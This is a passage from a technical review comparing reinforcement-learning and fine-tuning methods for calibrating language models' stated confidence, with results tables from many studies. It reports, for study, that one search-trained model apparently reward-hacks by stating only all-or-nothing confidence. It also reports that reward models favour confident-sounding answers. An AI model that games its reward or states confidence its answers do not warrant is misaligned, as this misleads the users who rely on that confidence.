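| Ni and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 63.8% | 60.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
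| Fan and colleagues, AIME 2024 | – | 61.0% | 56.4% | 62.4% |
| Fan and colleagues, seven mathematics tests | – | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v5 | – | 52.2% | 48.0% | 52.5% |

Fan and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the loss is real at this model size. RLCR scored below accuracy-only training on all seven mathematics tests and all four code tests, by an average of 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in code. The averages varied by about 1 point between training runs, so each gap is around three standard errors. The largest losses were again on AIME, with drops of 4.6 points on the 2024 exam and 6.9 on the 2025 exam, but RLCR lost only 1.0 point on the 2026 exam.

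Ni and colleagues found a larger loss, 6.3 points, when both prompts included the confidence request. They also found that DCPO scored 1.4 points below the accuracy-only model with the confidence request and 5.0 points below it with the plain prompt, so separate credit may not always prevent a loss of accuracy.

In their runs, RLCR fell further behind as training went on. On AIME 2024, the accuracy-only model with the plain prompt rose from 39.3% at step 40 to 44.0% at step 80 and 47.3% at step 120. RLCR's accuracy went from 37.0% to 37.7% and then fell to 32.3% at the same steps, while its average confidence dropped from 76% to 34%. On AMC 2024, more than 99% of its final confidence figures were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. This pattern would fit RLCR's weak incentive to be right at low confidence, but neither group tested that explanation.

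RLCR's lower accuracy might still be worthwhile if its confidence were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests, the confidence RLCR stated was better at this, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.78 for accuracy-only training. Fan and colleagues then calculated the accuracy-only model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to each possible digit, which needs no retraining. This raised its AUROC to 0.86, so the accuracy-only model had both higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than RLCR with stated confidence, as it did on code. RLCR still had the lower ECE, at 0.16 against 0.19 on mathematics and 0.08 against 0.16 on code.

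The loss did not appear at every model size. In single runs with smaller Qwen3 models, Fan and colleagues measured average mathematics scores of 49.4% for RLCR and 46.0% for accuracy-only training at 1.7 billion parameters, and 66.3% and 66.0% at 4 billion. With Qwen3-14B, Ni and colleagues found that RLCR scored 2.0 points below the plain-prompt baseline on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, but 2.7 and 1.3 points above the accuracy-only model when both models had to state their confidence. Ma and colleagues, using the same model, found that RLCR scored 3.3 and 5.0 points below accuracy-only training on those exams.

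## Later comparisons across model families and tasks

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR, while Ma and colleagues found losses of several points. Both groups worked mostly with Qwen models. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, using accuracy-only training, RLCR, Rewarding Doubt (which trains only the stated confidence) and a new method, calibration with semantic reward (CSR). They tested every model on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and three datasets not used in training (TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open). The models answered from memory, without the passages that usually come with HotpotQA.

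### Confidence from agreement between answers

A CSR model never states its confidence. Instead, the user samples 16 answers to the same question, and a second language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If group i holds a share pᵢ of the answers, the confidence is

exp(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum is the negative of the semantic entropy. Confidence is 1 if all 16 answers agree, 0.5 if they split into two equal groups and 0.06 if they all differ.

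This measure fails when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Accuracy-only training does nothing to prevent that, because every wrong answer gets zero reward whether or not it matches the others. One test question asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric (Justice Harlan). The accuracy-only Llama model answered "George Carlin" all 16 times, which gave a confidence of 1. The CSR model was also wrong every time, but its answers fell into 11 groups and its confidence was 0.11.

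CSR trains for this pattern by comparing the eight answers that GRPO samples for each question. The reward for an answer is

R = c + λs

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a right answer, s is the share of the other seven that agree with it. For a wrong answer, s is the share that disagree with it.

The agreement term alone can score wrong answers above right ones. If one answer is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways, s is 0 for the right answer and 1 for each wrong one. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on this term alone, its accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples. In the full method, λ starts at 0.8, so the right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0.8.

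But λ passes 1 halfway through training and ends at 1.2. At that weight, the lone right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1.2. Even two matching right answers earn only 1.17 each if the other six all differ. CSR can therefore still reward wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions late in training. Yu and colleagues don't measure how much this reduces accuracy, but they lowered the range of λ to 0.5–0.7 for the larger Qwen3-14B because the original range had reduced its accuracy.

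### Better than the base model, worse than accuracy-only training

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows average the relative changes from the base model over the three families.

| Model and test | Base | Accuracy-only | CSR | RLCR | Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 18.8 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 23.6 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
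| Mistral, HotpotQA | 24.6 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 24.6 |
| Llama, three other datasets | 49.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen, three other datasets | 36.4 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 36.1 |
| Mistral, three other datasets | 49.1 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 44.5 | 30.6 |
| Relative change, HotpotQA | – | +32.1% | +22.7% | +20.8% | +13.3% |
| Relative change, other datasets | – | +0.3% | −1.1% | −2.5% | −16.9% |

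On HotpotQA, accuracy-only training raised accuracy over the base model by an average of 6.7 percentage points. All three calibration methods also raised it, but by less, with CSR adding 4.7 points, RLCR 4.2 and Rewarding Doubt 2.6. CSR's gain was therefore about 30% smaller than that of accuracy-only training.

The comparison between CSR and accuracy-only training is fair because both used the same prompt, data and number of samples. CSR scored lower on HotpotQA in all three model families, but only the 3.8-point gap on Llama is probably too large to be explained by the choice of 1,000 questions. Llama also had the most to gain from training, partly because the base model refused to answer 12.6% of the HotpotQA questions.

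RLCR's results are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues kept its original training format, which supplies passages, but tested it without them. They scored RLCR and Rewarding Doubt on one answer per question, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, and averaged the other models' scores over 16 random samples. RLCR also writes out its reasoning, whereas the CSR and accuracy-only models were prompted for a short, direct answer. This difference might explain why the Qwen model trained with RLCR did better than the others on unfamiliar datasets.

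Some of the lost accuracy comes from abstention. The RLCR version of Qwen declined 12.8% of the HotpotQA questions and was right on 24.1% of those it answered, slightly more than the base model's 23.7%. Mistral trained with Rewarding Doubt declined 34.5% and was right on 38% of the rest. But on NQ-Open, the same Mistral model declined 27.6% of questions and was right on 27% of the rest, compared with 42% for the base model. Declining hard questions should have raised its accuracy on the ones it answered, so the model had probably become worse at answering.

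Yu and colleagues suggest that Mistral abstained because Rewarding Doubt gives its top score to any wrong answer with zero confidence, including an abstention. But the published method trains only the confidence, so either that training changed the answers indirectly or Yu and colleagues' reproduction trained the answers too. The original experiments, on other models, found accuracy changes of less than 2 points.

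Yu and colleagues also tested the Qwen models with the HotpotQA passages supplied, which is closer to RLCR's intended use. RLCR scored 69.7%, CSR 76.9% and accuracy-only training 77.7%. The 8-point gap between RLCR and accuracy-only training is larger than the 0.9 points Damani and colleagues found. However, the RLCR models were trained on questions with some passages removed, while the others were trained with all of them.

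At 14 and 32 billion parameters, RLCR had the highest average accuracy over the four datasets, but it was the only method that used the models' long-reasoning mode. It also had the worst calibration of any method, with an ECE of 0.34 at 14 billion parameters and 0.41 at 32 billion.

### Did RLCR make the ranking worse?

On HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC averaged 0.71 over the three families, 8.5% lower than the base models' 0.77. The base models' confidence came from agreement among 16 answers, while RLCR's was a single stated number. The result therefore shows that RLCR's stated confidence can rank answers worse than an external estimator applied to a model with no extra training. It does not show that RLCR training damaged the models' ability to rank their answers. When Damani and colleagues used stated confidence for both RLCR and the accuracy-only model, RLCR ranked answers better.

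CSR and accuracy-only training used the same estimator, so their rankings can be compared. CSR raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.81 to 0.91 for Llama, from 0.84 to 0.93 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.87 for Mistral. Its average AUGRC over the four datasets was lower (better) in every family, though only slightly for Llama (0.210 against 0.212). To calculate AUGRC, Yu and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least 8 of its 16 answers were correct. By this measure, CSR's better ranking slightly outweighed its lower accuracy.

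CSR's ranking advantage also held under four estimators that its training had not used. Its calibration advantage was less consistent. With an estimator fitted to graded answers, Llama had an average ECE of 0.029 without CSR training and 0.031 with it, so fitting an estimator calibrated Llama equally well without retraining.

### Search agents and the reward margin

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that call external tools while working on a question. They found that search made a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code interpreter made it less confident. On Natural Questions, the model's average confidence in wrong answers was 0.88 when it answered from memory and 0.95 after training with search. On AIME 2024, the average was 0.97 without tools and 0.87 after training with code. Their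 explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not.

They then trained three models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and state their confidence. One reward was RLCR's. Under it, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, exactly as much as a wrong answer with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues suspected that this overlap made training unstable on hard questions and tried two ways of creating a margin. One reduced the weight of the Brier penalty from 1 to 1/3. The other was a margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR):

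right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

Here q is the stated confidence, and β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The table shows accuracy averaged over NQ, HotpotQA and SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Accuracy-only | RLCR reward | Brier weight 1/3 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.1% | 22.6% | 36.3% | 37.1% |
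| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2% | 46.1% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 32.7% | 43.1% | 44.4% |

The largest drop in accuracy from RLCR on a single test was on NQ, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored 22.3% with RLCR, 43.1% with accuracy-only training, and 45.5% with MSCR.

RLCR also gave the lowest calibration error. On NQ, the small model's ECE was 0.09 with RLCR, compared with 0.53 for accuracy-only training and 0.30 for MSCR. The RLCR model's ECE and Brier score were identical to three decimal places, as happens when nearly every stated confidence is 0 or 1. If so, the other published figures imply that the model stated full confidence on about 31% of the questions, answered about 71% of those correctly, and got almost none of the rest right. That fits the reward hacking that Xuan and colleagues suspect.

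RLCR's calibrated confidence did not make up for its loss of accuracy. On NQ, the model's accuracy and AUROC imply an AUGRC of 0.312 with RLCR, 0.260 with accuracy-only training and 0.223 with MSCR (lower is better).

RLCR's proof still holds here, but its reward gives the model little incentive to be right when confidence is low. At 5% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.10 more than a wrong one under RLCR, and 0.70 more when the Brier weight is 1/3. These results support the case for a larger bonus more directly than Tan and colleagues' experiments did, because changing the Brier weight alone restored most or all of the lost accuracy.

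If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, MSCR's reward equals RLCR's reward with a Brier weight of β/(1 + β), multiplied by a constant. When β is 1/2, that weight is 1/3. If β₁ and β₂ differ, MSCR is no longer a proper scoring rule.

MSCR's apparent gains over accuracy-only training also warrant some caution. On NQ, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.1% with accuracy-only training and between 65.2% and 69.3% with every other reward, including RLCR's, so the accuracy-only run may just have gone badly. When Xuan and colleagues switched to a commercial web-search service, MSCR and accuracy-only training scored within 0.8 points of each other for all three models.

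### Decisions with a fixed set of options

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct label, on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks are multiple-choice questions and content moderation, where the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. Confidence is the probability of the token that gives the decision.

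GRPO was on average 2.8 points more accurate than supervised tuning over four datasets. Supervised tuning was much better calibrated, with an ECE between 0.06 and 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for GRPO. Reasoning alone could explain the difference in accuracy, because the GRPO models reasoned before deciding while the supervised models gave only a label. The comparison therefore doesn't show that better calibration lowered accuracy.

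Reasoning also explains the overconfidence. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label, the model switched to the new label at least 92% of the time and still gave it a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore reflected what the reasoning had concluded, not how likely that conclusion was to be right. Before any fine-tuning, at least 94% of sampled responses already gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had very few responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

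Their remedy takes the decision token out of GRPO's reward and trains it separately. The target is full probability on the chosen label if the answer was right, and equal probability on every label if it was wrong. This target still encourages some overconfidence. With two labels and an 80% chance of being right, the average target for the chosen label is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%.

ECE on CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice dataset used for training, fell by 4 to 8 points at the three model sizes. Average accuracy over all four datasets was 0.3 points higher than GRPO's, which supports Yaldiz and colleagues' claim that the method preserves accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, however, accuracy was unchanged at the smallest size but fell by 2.7 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 8 billion.

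### Separate confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, had the model state two confidence figures, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. Their reward is RLCR's minus a penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared difference between the two figures. For a wrong answer, it is 0.15 times the square of the reasoning confidence. They trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on Big-Math and tested them on mathematics and on six other datasets.

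| Model and tests | Base | Accuracy-only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.2% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 55.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, other | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 33.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama-8B, other | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

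Both calibration methods trailed accuracy-only training in mathematics for all three models, but small tests strongly affect these averages. RLCR's 7.4-point loss on Llama comes mostly from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. If every problem counted equally, the loss would be about 2.7 points, and RL-ARC would match accuracy-only training. On Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC scored 6 points lower than accuracy-only training on MATH-500, but solving one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems offset about half of that loss in the average.

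Lee and Lee also varied the two weights on Qwen2.5-7B. Mathematics accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 57.6% with no clear pattern, which suggests that training runs can differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to the reward. RLCR's 2-point deficit on that model is smaller than this 3.5-point spread.

On the other datasets, two of the three models scored lower after accuracy-only training than before it, and the drops were smaller with the calibration methods. Results were similar when Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA instead. Its GSM8K score fell from 73% to 49% with accuracy-only training, 66% with RLCR and 72% with RL-ARC. Damani and colleagues also found that RLCR preserved more mathematical ability during HotpotQA training. A confidence reward may therefore somewhat reduce a model's accuracy on the task it trains on while preserving more of its ability on other tasks, though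 no experiment has shown why.

RL-ARC also had a better risk-coverage curve. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the area under this curve (AURC, where lower is better) was 0.16 for RL-ARC, 0.20 for RLCR, and 0.22 for accuracy-only training when the model stated its own confidence. The accuracy-only model was 0.5 points more accurate than the RL-ARC model, and a separately trained confidence estimator raised its AUROC to 0.83, the same as RL-ARC's. On the other datasets, the estimator's AUROC was only 0.57, compared with 0.69 for RL-ARC.

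### Confidence that matches the model's own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models for a different goal, which they call faithful calibration. A model is faithfully calibrated if its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer with 100% confidence would meet this goal perfectly, so their reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

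RLMF asks the model to predict how faithful its own confidence figures are. When a response is more faithful than the average for its group, RLMF multiplies the training signal for faithfulness by a number between 1 and 2, depending on how accurate that prediction was. In the reported results, the method preserved accuracy across ten tasks. Correctness was part of the reward throughout, so this is not evidence that training for faithfulness alone would preserve accuracy.

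In the table below, figures separated by slashes are in the same order as the models. The results from Yu and colleagues are on HotpotQA, those from Xuan and colleagues are averages over three datasets, those from Lee and Lee are on mathematics, and those from Yaldiz and colleagues are on CommonsenseQA.

| Study and method | Models | Task | Baseline | Accuracy change (points) | ECE, baseline to method | Risk-coverage result |
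|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, CSR | Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-7B / Mistral-7B | Questions from memory | Accuracy-only | −3.8 / −1.1 / −0.8 | 0.26 to 0.10 / 0.30 to 0.12 / 0.25 to 0.10 | Better average AUGRC in all three |
| Yu and colleagues, RLCR | Same | Same | Accuracy-only | −2.6 / −4.5 / −0.3 | 0.26 to 0.18 / 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.25 to 0.21 | Worse average AUGRC in all three |
| Xuan and colleagues, RLCR reward | Qwen2.5-3B / Qwen2.5-7B / Qwen3-4B | Questions with search | Accuracy-only | −12.5 / −6.1 / −12.1 | 0.61 to 0.09 / 0.41 to 0.20 / 0.38 to 0.11 | None in the main text |
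| Xuan and colleagues, MSCR | Same | Same | Accuracy-only | +2.0 / +3.5 / −0.4 | 0.61 to 0.26 / 0.41 to 0.24 / 0.38 to 0.22 | None in the main text |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, separate decision-token training | Qwen3-1.7B / 4B / 8B | Multiple choice | GRPO | +0.1 / −2.7 / −1.4 | 0.24 to 0.16 / 0.17 to 0.13 / 0.15 to 0.11 | None in the main text |
| Lee and Lee, RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B / Qwen3-8B / Llama-8B | Mathematics | Accuracy-only | −2.0 / −0.6 / −7.4 | 0.40 to 0.22 / 0.32 to 0.16 / 0.35 to 0.29 | Better AURC for Qwen3-8B |
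| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC | Same | Same | Accuracy-only | −0.3 / −0.5 / −2.8 | 0.40 to 0.18 / 0.32 to 0.15 / 0.35 to 0.25 | Better AURC for Qwen3-8B |
| Liu and colleagues, RLMF | Several | Ten tasks | Standard reinforcement learning | Reported as preserved | Up to 63% better results than the baseline | Main results concern faithfulness |

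## Restoring calibration in preference-trained models

Most chat models go through preference training, which takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's choices scores the chat model's output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred.

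Preference training can ruin calibration while barely changing accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66, while accuracy changed by at most 3 points. A method that repairs calibration must therefore also preserve the quality of chat responses, the main thing preference training adds.

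### Preference collapse

The main study of how to restore calibration after preference training is *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). It traces the models' overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that matched them would give A 70% of the probability it assigns to the pair, but RLHF and DPO tend to push A's share well above that. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

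Divided opinion can't be the whole cause of the miscalibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning but worse calibration after DPO and reinforcement learning. For classification tasks, its DPO pairs matched the correct label with a random wrong one, so there was no disagreement for the model to exaggerate. The loss functions probably explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred response more strongly over the other.

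*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) proposes another cause: instruction-tuned models overrate answers because the answers are their own. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

### Is some calibration error unavoidable?

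Xiao and colleagues define a threshold, a*, as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy below a* is in the calibratable regime, where it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above a* is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

Their theorems concern the target calibration error (TCE), the average gap between a model's option probabilities and those of the ideal model at the threshold. For a model of accuracy a,

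TCE ≥ C × |a* − a|

where C is a positive constant of unknown size. They also prove that some model of accuracy a has a TCE of at most 2 × |a* − a|, and that classwise ECE, which checks the probability of every option, is never larger than TCE.

These results provide little information about how much calibration error a highly accurate model must have. ECE can be smaller than TCE, so a lower bound on TCE isn't a lower bound on ECE. ECE is above zero beyond the threshold, but this follows directly from the threshold's definition.

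The two bounds on TCE also assume that a model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could assign 100% probability to the right letter every time, which would give it perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero. The threshold would then be 100%, and no model could exceed it. The non-calibratable regime therefore exists only if real networks have limits that the theorems don't account for. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the threshold for a real architecture is an open problem.

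A correction after training can remove the calibration error even in a limited network. A model that is right on 83% of questions could keep all its answers and report 83% confidence in each. This would bring its expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The argument about limited networks, like the gradient-conflict proposition, therefore doesn't show that better calibration must reduce accuracy.

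### One method for each regime

For the calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the preference-trained model to predict the letter of the correct answer. The version they report is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whose loss already rewards accurate probabilities. They left out a separate calibration term because adding one made little difference.

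The method for the non-calibratable regime, regularized CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy much further. It adds a calibration term in three steps, repeated in each pass through the data:

1. Sort the questions into bins by the probability of the model's top option.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
3. Train the top option's probability towards that accuracy, and spread the rest over the other options in their existing order.

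If the model is right on 75% of the questions it answers with more than 90% confidence, for example, the target for those questions is 75%.

The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained them on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice datasets (MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA) and tested them on 2,000 others from the same datasets. For the out-of-domain test, they used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The baseline was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw option scores by one number, fitted on separate questions, before converting them to probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing which option scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. Each cell below gives accuracy followed by ECE.

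| Model and test | Before repair | Temperature scaling (ECE only) | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, in domain | 62.3%, 0.195 | 0.113 | 64.1%, 0.024 | 83.4%, 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, out of domain | 78.1%, 0.121 | 0.068 | 80.0%, 0.069 | 79.9%, 0.081 |
| Vicuna-7B, in domain | 43.4%, 0.142 | 0.060 | 44.8%, 0.038 | 60.2%, 0.047 |
| Vicuna-7B, out of domain | 52.3%, 0.085 | 0.022 | 61.7%, 0.033 | 60.4%, 0.067 |
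| OLMo-2-7B, in domain | 62.1%, 0.156 | 0.067 | 66.1%, 0.054 | 85.1%, 0.099 |
| OLMo-2-7B, out of domain | 66.4%, 0.133 | 0.116 | 70.9%, 0.023 | 71.0%, 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B, in domain | 63.3%, 0.201 | 0.080 | 65.1%, 0.065 | 83.0%, 0.098 |
| Mistral-7B, out of domain | 75.7%, 0.132 | 0.099 | 78.6%, 0.042 | 77.7%, 0.073 |

CFT improved both accuracy and calibration in all eight comparisons. It also left chat quality about the same, changing scores by at most 0.6 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a stronger model judges the responses.

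CFT's lead over temperature scaling is less secure. CFT had the lower ECE in six of the eight comparisons with ten bins, but in only five with 14 bins. For OLMo out of domain, temperature scaling's ECE was 0.116 with ten bins and 0.027 with 14, while CFT's was 0.023 with ten and 0.057 with 14, so their order reversed.

RCFT's calibration term did little to improve calibration in three of the four models. Without the term, in-domain accuracy was between 83% and 91%. Adding it lowered accuracy by 6 points for Llama, 23 for Vicuna, 3 for OLMo and 8 for Mistral, but clearly reduced ECE only for Vicuna, from 0.12 to 0.05. A more useful comparison would have applied temperature scaling, which doesn't change accuracy, to the models trained without the term.

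The size of the in-domain gains is also puzzling. Training on just 3,000 questions without the calibration term raised Vicuna's accuracy from 43% to 83%. RCFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points in domain but only 2 to 8 points out of domain. Overlap between the training and test questions could produce this pattern, though Xiao and colleagues report no evidence of overlap.

### A less favourable retest

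*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper, reports much worse results for CFT. It used CFT as a baseline for a new method and tested the same four models on multiple-choice questions from all four of the original datasets. The models were trained on similar questions for the in-domain results and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, for the out-of-domain results. Cells again give accuracy and then ECE.

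| Model | Before repair | CFT, in domain | CFT, out of domain | Temperature scaling ECE, in / out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 66.8%, 0.178 | 71.7%, 0.241 | 64.1%, 0.171 | 0.022 / 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.7%, 0.058 | 56.4%, 0.239 | 42.2%, 0.175 | 0.029 / 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.7%, 0.112 | 69.4%, 0.237 | 62.5%, 0.181 | 0.059 / 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8%, 0.335 | 67.2%, 0.245 | 49.3%, 0.204 | 0.056 / 0.274 |

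In domain, CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points but made calibration worse for three of the four models. Out of domain, three models lost accuracy, with Mistral down by more than 10 points. The retest used different training settings and a different mix of questions from the original study. Its larger gains in accuracy suggest that the models fitted the training answers more closely. A model that has memorized its training answers can lower the loss further by becoming more certain, even though the loss is a proper scoring rule. This may explain the worse calibration, but neither paper tests it.

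Temperature scaling calibrated the models very well when it was fitted on similar questions, and it didn't reduce accuracy. On out-of-domain questions, it made calibration worse for Llama and Vicuna. Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, trains the model to spread its probability over more options while still fitting the training answers. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) out of domain for all four models. Accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +0.3 points for three of them, but Mistral's fell by 8.2 points.

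Hu and colleagues tried a simpler repair that needs no further training, blending the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, the best blend scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its ECE was 0.07, against 0.32 for the tuned model. The best proportion varied between benchmarks, so choosing it by test score probably overstates the gain in accuracy. Blending also makes the model worse at following instructions and can weaken its safety training. Still, the result suggests that tuned models could often be better calibrated without losing accuracy.

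### Reward models that prefer confident responses

Xiao and colleagues repaired models after preference training, whereas Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed the training itself in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They studied confidence that models state in words, on a scale from 0 to 10. To two copies of the same response, they added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3), respectively. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the response. A chat model trained on these rewards can therefore earn a higher reward just by stating high confidence.

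Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model used with proximal policy optimization (PPO), their reinforcement learning algorithm. Each preferred or rejected response appears with both high and low confidence. The reward model learns to score preferred responses higher with high confidence and rejected responses higher with low confidence.

The second remedy, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but changes the calculation:

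r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the response with its confidence statement removed, Δ is a running average of past rewards, s is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is a weight set to 2. High confidence raises the reward for a better-than-average response and lowers it for a worse one.

At that weight, each point of improvement in the response adds 2s points to the reward, so improvement counts double at full confidence and not at all at zero confidence. This resembles RLCR's weak incentive to be right at low confidence. A weight above 2 would reward worse responses at the lowest confidence levels. Leng and colleagues compared weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose 2 because calibration was their main concern. PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule. Its reward is linear in s, so the best confidence is always 0 or 10, depending on whether the response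 is better than average.

The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 prompts, some of which asked for confidence. Neither method needs an answer key, which is an advantage for chat. The table shows average accuracy and ECE over six datasets on which the models answered without showing their working. MT-Bench scores chat responses out of 10, and Arena-Hard gives a percentage. The "Confidence prompts" control used the same prompts as PPO-M with the original reward model.

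| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before PPO | 51.5% | 0.43 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Llama, PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama, PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.46 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| Llama, PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama, PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral, before PPO | 55.2% | 0.40 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Mistral, PPO | 55.7% | 0.40 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
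| Mistral, PPO with confidence prompts | 55.4% | 0.41 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| Mistral, PPO-M | 55.7% | 0.33 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral, PPO-C | 55.1% | 0.35 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary PPO, and the chat scores changed slightly in both directions. PPO-C on Llama showed some sign of a trade-off. As the weight rose from 0.5 to 2, average ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.33, but the Arena-Hard score also fell, from 14.7% to 13.7%.

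The gain in calibration was modest, however, and the ranking of answers by confidence did not improve. Average AUROC for Llama was 0.55 with PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. The corresponding averages for Mistral were 0.54, 0.52 and 0.54. The models mostly became less confident in right and wrong answers alike, which would hardly help a user decide which answers to discard.

Adding PPO-M's loss to DPO worked better. In a Mistral model that had already been through DPO, it lowered average ECE on the same six datasets from 0.40 to 0.26 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. Accuracy rose slightly, from 55.7% to 56.4%, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4% to 15.9%. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached the same accuracy and an ECE of 0.32, so about half the drop in ECE came from the data. The data alone didn't improve AUROC.

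### Beyond multiple choice

Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration only on multiple-choice questions, reading confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The model answers with a single letter and no working, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models, which usually give one option a probability close to 1 by the time they answer. A better spread of probability over four letters also doesn't necessarily mean better confidence in a written answer, because an open question has no fixed list of options.

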